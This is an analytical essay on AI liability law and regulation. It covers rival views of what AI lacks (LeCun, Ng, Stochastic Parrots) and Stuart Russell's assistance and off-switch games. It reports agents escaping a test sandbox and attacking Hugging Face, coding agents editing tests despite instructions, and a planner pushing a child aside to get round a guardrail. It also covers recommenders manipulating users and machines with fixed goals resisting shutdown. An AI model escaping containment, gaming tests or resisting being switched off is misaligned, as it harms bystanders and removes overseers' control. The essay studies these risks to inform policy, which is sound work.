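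*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) makes a similar reply. Marcus agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but denied that this was an argument against rules. He wrote that aviation has and needs both liability and rules, and that he saw no reason why AI should be different. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, independent checks, incident investigations, and liability.

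Regulation can make lawsuits work better, because standards and accident reports help a court decide what counted as reasonable care. But some proposals would weaken lawsuits by limiting a developer's liability if it follows approved practices or passes an outside audit. Under those proposals, a lax standard would fail the public and also protect the company. Sacks's objection therefore holds for approval that replaces liability, but not for approval that leaves liability in place.

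People who favor liability over regulation also disagree about who should pay. Hawley wanted to open the courts to anyone with a complaint against a developer. a16z wants courts to presume that users are responsible for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault. Its guide also suggests capping damages, leaving some cases to public prosecutors instead of private citizens, and having each defendant pay only its own share. If a court found a bankrupt fraudster 80% responsible for a $1 million loss and the developer 20%, the victim would collect only $200,000. Under the alternative, joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full amount from the developer.

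The firm argues that a developer facing heavy liability would refuse whole categories of useful requests, and that only large companies could afford the lawsuits. It held a similar position before liability became a popular alternative to regulation. Fortune (2024) reported that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, called SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, the worst of hundreds of proposals because it made developers liable.

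### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, supports liability because he fears a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Ordinary damages do little to prevent these disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has.

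Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million, or 1% of the expected harm. A $50 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but save the firm only $5 million in expected liability, so the firm has no financial reason to take it. As Weil notes in his Noema essay, once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the firm, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

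The gap depends on the size of the firm. A company worth $1 trillion would face the full $1 billion, so ordinary liability restrains a large company more than a startup running the same risk. Insurance can help when damages exceed what a firm can pay, but no insurer could cover the worst cases. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him that February.

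Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts usually impose them to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would have courts impose them when an AI system causes a smaller, compensable accident that reveals a risk of an uninsurable one. The firm would then pay in advance, while it still exists, for the disaster it risked causing.

Suppose the same $10 billion firm also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $20 million of damage. Under ordinary liability, the firm doesn't pay for $990 million of the expected catastrophic harm. To make the firm cover this amount in expectation, a court would have to add $990 million ÷ 0.10, or $9.9 billion, to the damages for the smaller accident. The table gives the expected savings from three precautions, in millions of dollars.

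| What the precaution halves | Public saves | Firm saves, ordinary damages | Firm saves, punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risks | 501 | 6 | 501 |
| The smaller accident only | 1 | 1 | 496 |
| The catastrophe only | 500 | 5 | 5 |

For a precaution that reduces both risks, the firm's interest now matches the public's exactly. But the firm also has a huge incentive to prevent only the smaller accidents, which would remove the warnings and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. Weil acknowledges this problem in a reply to a commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That solves the problem in the second row if courts can tell which precautions reduce both risks, but not the one in the third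 row, because a precaution specific to the catastrophe still saves the firm almost nothing.

Warning accidents also have to be fairly common. If the smaller accident had a 1% chance instead of 10%, the court would need to add $99 billion to the damages, but the firm has only $10 billion. Its expected payment for such accidents would be at most $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm from the catastrophe.

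A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If it estimated the risk at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall from $9.9 billion to $990 million, and AI experts' estimates differ by much more than a factor of ten. Existing law is another obstacle, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 495 times as much.

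Weil admits that his prescriptions are controversial. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that tort law, the branch of law that covers such injuries, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem with advanced AI, which is that the people who create the risk don't bear most of it. He argues that charging them for it would let them find the cheapest ways to reduce it. The reply is convincing for moderate harms. For extreme ones, a judge would need roughly the same knowledge as a regulator, and only after an accident.

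### The law in December 2026

The United States still has no federal law that sets out when AI developers are liable. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and give people a federal right to sue. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the grounds, which include careless design, inadequate warnings, and selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. People would have four years to sue. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before it became law, which may raise questions of fairness, according to the National Law Review. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed the bill as introduced, the first stage.

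Hawley now wants regulation as well as lawsuits. In September 2023, four months after his exchange with Marcus, he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal published a bipartisan framework that included a licensing body and a right to sue. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed in September 2026 for a vote on a federal program to test and monitor AI.

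Hawley's newest liability bill, with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for AI agents that hack, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill's standard for developers resembles negligence. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. At Hawley's hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He warned that prosecutors may struggle with hacking laws that require proof of intent, because legislators wrote them with human criminals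 in mind.

A week later, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters for agents because they can harm people who have never used the product. For example, there was no customer to complain in the Hugging Face incident, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and tried to steal data.

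Courts have been applying existing law to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict for later courts to consider.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California for negligence and defective design. They alleged that the company had deliberately designed ChatGPT to foster emotional dependence. Around the same time, OpenAI said that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Either the misspecified objective the parents alleged or the unreliability OpenAI acknowledged could support a claim of defective design.

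Warnings to users may not protect companies everywhere. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users could check the answers. The Georgia court that ruled for OpenAI in the radio host's defamation case had given weight to ChatGPT's warnings about errors.

The European Union has chosen product liability over a special law for AI. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault had caused a loss. The revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Victims will have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes it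 excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume either one if it is likely. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a company's lost profits.

Constantin compares this choice with Sacks's preference for liability over approval. The two are only partly alike, because the EU also has the AI Act, which imposes duties on developers whether or not anyone has been harmed. The EU's combination is closer to what Marcus wants.

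### Why opponents agree on liability, and where they part

Liability attracts people with opposing diagnoses of AI's problems because a court can order compensation without deciding which diagnosis is right. Marcus supports it because he considers AI unreliable. Miriam Vogel, a former Justice Department official who leads the nonprofit EqualAI, expects lawsuits over agents for nearly the opposite reason. She told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that a more capable algorithm will do anything in its power to achieve its goal. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which mainly asks for limits on computing power, has asked for clearer liability. Sacks's position assumes only that courts can discipline companies without slowing the country down, so it doesn't depend on a particular diagnosis.

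The agreement weakens once someone has to prove causation. When an AI agent deletes a database, logs usually record its commands. If a terrorist uses several models, a textbook and a laboratory to make a pathogen, a court may be unable to determine how much any one model contributed. Even under strict liability, which removes the need to prove fault, the plaintiff must still prove causation. People worried about misuse therefore have more reason than people worried about faulty products to want controls before release, unless they accept a16z's view that the user is the one to punish.

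Companies' own warnings may help plaintiffs prove their case. VandeHei and Allen point out that product liability often depends on whether a company could foresee the harm, and AI executives have described the dangers in public for years. This gives company lawyers a reason to discourage frank warnings, which would hurt everyone who relies on those warnings. a16z's proposal to protect companies that report failures promptly would reduce this problem, and regulators could also require such reports.

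The record since 2023 favors Hawley on speed more than Marcus expected. Congress has created neither an AI agency nor a federal right to sue, while the Florida case went from filing to settlement in about 15 months. Authors who sued Anthropic for copying pirated books won a $1.5 billion settlement about a year after filing. But both cases had identifiable victims and records of what had happened, and a year is long enough for developers to release several new models. Lawsuits can change how a company designs its next chatbot, but they are much less useful against an agent that is already attacking a hospital.

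Beliefs about what AI lacks matter most to the case for liability when the harm would be irreversible. Weil's punitive damages depend on smaller accidents that happen before the large one and have the same cause. An unreliable system produces such accidents all the time, so his proposal works best for the kind of AI that Marcus describes. A capable system that pursued the wrong goal but behaved well until it could do great damage would cause few of them, leaving courts little to penalize in time. People who expect that kind of system need someone with the power to stop a model before it does harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering such a power in September 2026, alongside a legal duty of care for AI companies.

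## Systems without understanding: new designs, rules for uses, or checks on companies

A power to block models before release is worth having only if some model could do great harm. Some prominent researchers doubt that language models could, because they think these systems don't understand the world they describe. That would be a more basic flaw than unreliability, because thorough testing can show where an erratic system fails but can't make it understand the world.

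People who believe current AI lacks understanding still favor very different interventions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants engineers to build a different kind of AI and governments not to regulate research. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors want governments to impose legal duties on AI companies. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, agrees with much of LeCun's policy but bases his position on a different view of what AI understands.

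### A machine that predicts before it acts

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems train on vastly more examples and still make mistakes that people don't. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) suggests that world models explain the difference. A new driver already knows enough about how objects move to expect a skid when taking a bend too fast, whereas a machine without that knowledge may need thousands of trials to learn it.

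LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the same diagnosis to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) said language models had "limited abilities to reason" and pointed out that a child easily learns to clear a table and fill a dishwasher, which no robot could do. He added that the models couldn't plan and could only retrieve plans from their training data and adapt them.

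He calls his alternative "objective-driven AI". Suppose a robot built this way has to clear a table. According to the 2022 paper, it would go through these steps:

1. A perception module turns camera images into a compact description of the current situation, *s*[0].
2. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a sequence of actions, such as picking up a knife and carrying it to the dishwasher.
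3. The world model predicts the situation after each action. In symbols, *s*[*t*+1] = Pred(*s*[*t*], *a*[*t*]), where *a*[*t*] is the action at step *t*.
4. A cost module assigns each predicted situation a number, *C*(*s*[*t*]), that is higher for worse situations, and adds up the numbers.
5. The planner changes the actions to lower the total and runs the prediction again, until it settles on a cheap plan. It doesn't have to guess, because it can calculate how a small change to an action would affect the cost.
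6. The robot carries out only the first action or two, then looks again and makes a new plan.
7. It stores the situations and their costs in memory for later training.

Another module, the configurator, prepares the other modules for each task. Control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s, but they wrote the models themselves. LeCun's robot would instead learn its world model, largely by watching.

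The safety of the design depends on the cost, which has two parts:

*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) + TC(*s*)

Each IC is an intrinsic cost, which engineers write and training can't change, and each *u* is its weight. An intrinsic cost could be high near a fire or when the robot holds a dangerous tool, and low when people nearby look happy. TC is the critic, which is trained to estimate future intrinsic costs. LeCun wanted the intrinsic costs fixed to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". In 2023 he told the senators that such systems would plan their answers to satisfy "constraints and guardrails", which would make them safer and easier to control than language models.

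This would partly address the worry that nobody knows what objectives a language model has learned, because engineers would have written the intrinsic terms themselves and could read them.

### How a planner gets around a guardrail

An objective that people can read may still be the wrong one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, described a boat-racing program whose designers had rewarded it for points. He said the program learned that crashing the boat scored better than racing. Ding said everybody was trying to do the right thing, but the accident still happened (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

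The same could happen in the kitchen. Suppose the planner picks the plan with the fewest penalty points. Each second of delay adds 1 point, and engineers add a guardrail of 100 points for carrying a knife within a meter of a person. If a child is standing in the way, walking past adds 100 points and waiting for the child to leave adds 20, so the robot waits, as the engineers intended. But it could also put down the knife, push the child aside and pick the knife up again. If that takes five seconds, it adds 5 points, and the planner chooses it. The engineers can add a penalty for pushing, but the planner will then look for the plan with the next lowest total, and a better world model lets it find more such plans.

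The 2022 design has its own weaknesses. Its terms are fixed, but the configurator sets their weights and so can weaken a guardrail. If it cut the weight on the knife rule from 1 to 0.1, the penalty for walking past the child would fall to 10, less than the penalty for waiting. A guardrail that only adds to a sum is also weaker than a constraint that no plan may break. LeCun's 2023 wording therefore describes something stricter than his 2022 formula.

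The terms also apply to the robot's description of the situation, not to the situation itself. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an analysis on an online forum, notes that every module except the actor and the intrinsic cost is a trained neural network. If the perception network mistakes the child for a chair, the rule about people doesn't apply. Because planning is slow, LeCun would also have the robot turn practiced plans into quick reactions, which use neither the world model nor the cost. The guardrails would then affect behavior only through what the robot had learned from earlier plans, and it could fail in unfamiliar situations much as a language model does.

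LeCun argues in the paper that writing an objective is much simpler than programming every behavior, and that the result is more robust because the machine adapts when conditions change. He is probably right about both, but the same adaptability produces the plan to push the child. A machine with an accurate world model and a good planner pursues its objective effectively. If language models really lack these parts, adding them would fix the fault LeCun sees but also make a misspecified objective more dangerous.

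### Why LeCun would leave research alone

At the 2023 hearing, LeCun distinguished basic technology from the products companies build on it. He accepted rules for products such as driver-assistance systems and software that reads medical images. He also welcomed transparency requirements and standards for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. But he didn't want open basic technology "regulated out of existence".

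He gave several reasons. Open models spread quickly through the economy, which he thought favored the United States. Outsiders can find and fix their flaws, and he said users were constantly reporting problems with Meta's Llama 2. He also expected AI assistants to one day handle nearly all of people's dealings with the digital world, and thought it too dangerous for a few companies to own the systems that held all human knowledge.

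The diagnosis strengthens this case, although LeCun didn't spell out how. If current models can't plan, they can't plan and carry out a takeover, so restricting them prevents little. Machines that could plan would have a different design, which he expected to take another decade or so. Rules written for language models would therefore cover the wrong machines and might delay the research that could produce safer ones.

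The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, doubted that companies should judge the risks themselves. When LeCun said that was what regulation was for, Warner replied that Congress had done nothing about social media. LeCun admitted that social media companies had failed to predict some harms, perhaps out of naivety, but said they had fixed most problems as soon as they could.

His views have hardened since. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and he now chairs AMI Labs, a world-model company that has raised a reported $1 billion. He therefore has a financial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end, as he had an interest in open models at Meta. In June 2026 he said that blocking an AI because one believes it is dangerous is like medieval obscurantism, a remark that appears in the headline of *Yann LeCun, padrino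 de la IA* (Alcolea, 2026).

Yann LeCun now makes a weaker claim about what language models lack than he did in 2023, when he said that they cannot reason or plan. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026)). He acknowledged that AI could prove theorems, while robots still struggled with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. This newer claim is less reassuring about safety, because an AI agent does not need to understand physics to break into a computer network.

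OpenAI's agents did that to the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain software during tests. Less than two weeks later, he said better architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026).

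Better sandboxes would surely have helped. But a system that does what it was asked in a way nobody wanted fits the optimizer diagnosis at least as well as LeCun's. His design wouldn't have prevented the escape either, because the agents companies use today are language models with no cost module to hold his guardrails. For now, his safety plan for these agents is ordinary security engineering, done by the companies he says don't understand security.

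### Rules for uses

Andrew Ng made a similar distinction in December 2023, at a closed Senate forum on the risks of AI. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) argued that governments should regulate applications of AI but not the technology. The technology is mathematics that engineers can use for many purposes, while an application is a product with a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. Regulators can say what they want from a medical device but not from a general tool. Ng also thought that a model's size was as poor a measure of its danger as horsepower is of an electric motor's.

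Ng wanted rules to become stricter with the danger of the use and the number of people it reached, so a chatbot with 100 million users would face more of them than a research project with 100. Gary Marcus proposed a safety review for systems at that scale. Ng didn't, but he wanted large platforms to give government agencies, academics and journalists data about their effects. He asked whether companion chatbots might be manipulating people into falling in love with them, and said that without such data the public might find out only by luck. Lawsuits against Character.AI later raised similar questions.

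The line between technology and application is hard to draw for AI agents. In Ng's account, a system that a company is testing in its data center, with no outside users, is technology. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still at that stage, so rules that covered only applications would have taken effect too late. LeCun's distinction between research and products has the same gap. The gap would matter little if systems under test couldn't affect anyone outside the company, but by July 2026 some could.

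### One in ten million

Ng also tried to estimate the chance of human extinction by dividing one scenario into three steps and multiplying his estimates of the chance of each over the next 100 years. The table compares his figures with those of a hypothetical, more worried person.

| Step | Ng | More worried |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 0.1% | 10% |
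| Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it | 1% | 50% |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | 1% | 10% |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200 |

Ng treated his figures for the individual steps as upper limits. He noted that at one chance in ten million per century, the scenario would happen about once in a billion years. The other column gives 0.5% per century, or about once in 20,000 years, which is 50,000 times as likely. The two columns differ by a factor of 100 on the first step, 50 on the second and 10 on the third.

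The diagnosis mainly affects the first step. Ng chose less than 0.1% because he thought advanced systems were "already smart enough to know" that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. On this view, a system told to reduce carbon emissions would not decide to kill everyone. His reasoning relies on AI understanding people fairly well, which is nearly the opposite of LeCun's diagnosis. Someone who agreed with LeCun could also choose a tiny number, reasoning that a system that can't plan can't pursue such a goal.

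People who see AI as a capable optimizer have a different objection, that a system can represent what people want without acting on it. In *ImpossibleBench*, coding agents often changed the tests although the instructions prohibited it. This shows that Ng's reason isn't enough to support 0.1%, but changing tests is a long way from planning to kill anyone, and the result doesn't show that 10% is right.

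His figure also has to cover every leading system for a century. If there were 1,000 of them and their risks were independent, each could have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about three million test runs without a failure.

Multiplying the steps is valid only if each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The rule is

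P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

One percent may be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the other systems would miss a rogue system under normal conditions. But companies train their systems by similar methods on similar data, so whatever made one go wrong might have affected the others. A system that can hide its goal from its developers might also hide it from other AI systems, and the same skill would help it gain dangerous abilities.

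Suppose Ng is right that the first step has a 0.1% chance, but the second has a 50% chance once the first has happened, and the third has a 10% chance once both have. The combined chance is 0.1% × 50% × 10%, or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times his estimate. If the first step always led to the other two, the combined chance would be 1 in 1,000, the highest possible without raising the figure for the first step. Dependence between the steps can also lower the risk, because an early failed attempt might lead people to tighten their defenses.

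Ng described his calculation as an illustration with debatable assumptions, and it leaves out disasters that kill fewer people or that take control away from people without killing anyone. He wanted agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to list the steps to each kind of catastrophe and estimate them properly, which is sensible whichever column is closer to the truth. But he had already concluded that the extinction risk was vanishingly small, and that fear of it was discouraging students from entering the field and distracting Congress from products that were actually dangerous.

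### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell also think that talk of powerful machine minds distracts from real harm, but they blame the companies far more than Ng does. Their 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" ("stochastic" means partly random), argued that a language model combines words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent text being written by a person.

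"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" drew conclusions from this about people and data rather than about better architectures. It argued that internet text overrepresents the people who write most of it, so a model trained on it repeats their prejudices, and its fluency makes them persuasive. It also argued that the energy used for training harms communities that gain little from the models. The paper recommended that developers collect no more data than they could document and consider who might be hurt before they started building. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper, and the company fired Mitchell two months later.

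In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the parrots paper as evidence of risk, and the paper's four authors publicly objected. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media, but rejected its "fearmongering and AI hype", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that someone had added LeCun's name to the letter, but he hadn't signed it.

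The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, published the reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The statement says that present harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. It also accuses companies of taking data on a huge scale and asks that the law require them to disclose their training data. Mitchell told a reporter that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

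Their later work recommends different responses to AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" largely as a marketing term and encourage workers and the public to resist it. Mitchell and three colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as they hand over more control. Mitchell's position is now closer to restricting a technology than the 2023 reply was, and the argument applies even if the agents understand nothing.

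The claim that language models merely recombine text is harder to defend now that they prove new theorems, but most of the demands made alongside it don't depend on it. Even if a system understood everything it wrote, its developers could have trained it on text they took without permission and paid people badly to label its training data. The claim matters more to the argument against blaming the system itself, which is that blaming something without a mind excuses the company that released it.

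### Who is being harmed, and who can be trusted

The three camps agree on more than their tone suggests, since all of them want more transparency and doubt that current AI will wipe out humanity. LeCun told the Senate that watermarking images, sound and video was feasible if the industry adopted a common standard, though he thought it worked badly for text. LeCun and the parrots camp are also both suspicious of people who warn of extinction. He says many in AI safety have an agenda, by which he means effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on AI risk. The 2023 reply, quoted in Axbom (2023), criticized the Future of Life Institute as a "longtermist" organization, meaning one that gives great weight to the distant future.

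Bender, Gebru and their co-authors disagree with Ng about who is being harmed now. They point to data workers, people whose writing companies have taken, and people whom biased systems treat unfairly. These harms begin while a company is collecting data and training a model, before anyone has built an application, so rules for applications would miss many of them. Ng worries about people hurt by particular products, but he also thinks burdens on the underlying technology would harm small companies that can't afford to comply, and patients and students who would go without useful tools.

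How far people trust companies also affects which interventions they favor. Ng suspects that large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain licensing rules that shut out competitors, so he wants to protect open-source developers. LeCun trusts companies to repair their products but not to own the technology alone. The Stochastic Parrots authors don't expect a company to reveal its data or pay its workers fairly unless the law requires it. Two of them lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over the paper, which is unlikely to have made them more trusting.

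Someone who changed their mind about this premise could switch policies while keeping the same diagnosis. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity and that the recent incidents were "totally preventable". Someone who agreed but didn't expect the labs to improve on their own would have good reason to want a law setting minimum standards for sandboxes and outside inspectors to check them, even during research.

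## Misspecified objectives: machines that are unsure what people want

A better sandbox limits the damage when a system goes wrong. Stuart Russell instead wants to change what the system is trying to do, because he thinks AI researchers made a mistake about this when the field began.

AI researchers borrowed from philosophy and economics the idea that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives. For example, a programmer defines checkmate and the chess program pursues it. In his written testimony from July 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) called this the "standard model" and noted that control theory, statistics and economics use the same model.

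The standard model suits chess because nothing outside the board matters. In most other settings, people leave things they care about out of the objective. An office manager who tells a control system to minimize the heating bill also wants the staff to be warm, but the system can minimize the bill by turning the heating off. King Midas made the same kind of mistake when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, because that included his food. A weak system may never find the loophole. Russell warned that more intelligent ones could also block human interference, acquire resources and deceive people to achieve the objective they had been given.

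### Recommendation algorithms

Russell's main real-world example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies train it to maximize clicks or time spent on the platform. It can do this by learning what users like, but also by changing what they like.

Suppose an algorithm shows someone 1,000 posts. If it chooses posts that match the person's existing tastes, the person clicks on 20% of them, for a total of 200 clicks. If it instead uses the first 200 posts to push the person toward angrier politics, the person clicks on only 10% of those but 40% of the remaining 800, for a total of 340 clicks. Training that rewards total clicks favors the second strategy, even if nobody at the company intended it and the algorithm has no concept of politics. Russell thinks people with extreme views are easier to predict, so he expects this process to polarize users.

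According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told the senators that the algorithms had learned to manipulate people and polarize societies. He made the same claim in his written testimony, but the evidence he cited there was theoretical analysis and simulations. He said outsiders couldn't run the large experiments needed to test this because the companies wouldn't cooperate, and he asked for a law giving researchers access.

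Gary Marcus lists recommendation engines among the older, deterministic AI systems that have never unexpectedly hacked a website. He is talking about sudden acts that nobody foresaw, while Russell is talking about slow damage from software that works as designed. Recommendation engines still show how their remedies differ. A recommender that raised clicks every day for ten years would pass almost any test of reliability, but Russell would still want to replace its objective.

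### Goals that nobody wrote

The engineers who build a recommender know its objective. Russell thinks developers know less about a language model's goals, because the model learns to imitate people, who write with goals in mind. He suggested that a model learns these goals as "modes", much as it learns separate languages from mixed text, and that something in a conversation can switch one on. The goals can conflict, so a model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

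He illustrated this with a February 2023 conversation between the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose and a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that called itself Sydney. The chatbot declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. Roose tried to change the subject, at one point to garden rakes, but for pages the chatbot kept returning to love. Microsoft then limited conversations to five prompts.

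Russell thought the conversation had activated a "marry me" goal in Sydney. Someone who sees language models as pattern-matchers could say that Sydney was just continuing a familiar story, and the transcript isn't enough to tell which account is right. The imitation theory also covers less of today's training than it did in 2023, because developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, where models also get goals from whatever the scoring program happens to reward.

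### Assistance games

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its objective, which researchers formalize as an assistance game. Assistance games were earlier called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, because the machine infers a person's preferences from their behavior, with the person's help.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by these parts:

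- a set of states *s*, which describe the situation
- a set of actions *a*ᴴ for the human and a set of actions *a*ᴿ for the machine
- a set of possible preferences θ, each a full description of what the person might want
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players share
- a starting distribution *p*(*s*, θ), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

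The human knows θ and the machine doesn't. Both try to maximize the same expected total:

*J* = E[ Σ γ^(*t*−1) *R*(*s*[*t*], *a*ᴴ[*t*], *a*ᴿ[*t*]; θ) ]

The human's choices can depend on θ, while the machine's can depend only on what it has observed so far. The machine learns about θ by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability that a person with those preferences would act as the human did, then rescales the results so they add to 1.

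The coding agent that edits its tests might start with a 50% probability that the developer only wants the tests to pass and a 50% probability that the developer wants working software. It changes a test, and the developer changes it back. If 5% of developers who only want passing tests would do that, and 60% of those who want working software would, the probability that this developer wants working software rises to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%.

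Today's assistants learn from human ratings instead, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this can reward deception, because raters can be fooled. It also gives a model little reason to ask a question before answering, because raters usually judge one answer at a time. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so fooling them gains nothing, and asking a question can lead to a higher reward later.

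### The off-switch game

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) worked out when a machine that is unsure of its objective would let people turn it off.

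In their game, a machine is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person, but the machine doesn't know *U*. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

A person who knows *U* and never makes a mistake will allow the action only if *U* is positive. The three options are therefore worth:

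- acting: E[*U*]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(*U*, 0)]

Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, deferring is at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. Deferring has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person stops the action in the bad cases. Deferring is worth 4.5 more, so a machine that maximizes expected value would leave its off switch alone without being programmed to obey.

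This works only because the person's decision carries information. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the machine off, waiting would be worth 1.25, half as much as acting.

Real people fall somewhere between a coin and perfect judgment. Let *e* be the probability that the person makes the wrong choice. The person now blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 15 × *e* = 7 − 11.5*e*.

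This beats acting only if *e* is below 4.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 0.39. The machine will accept a lot of human error when it is only 70% sure, but that limit falls quickly as it becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring, no human error | Deferring, 5% human error | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 6.4 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 14% |
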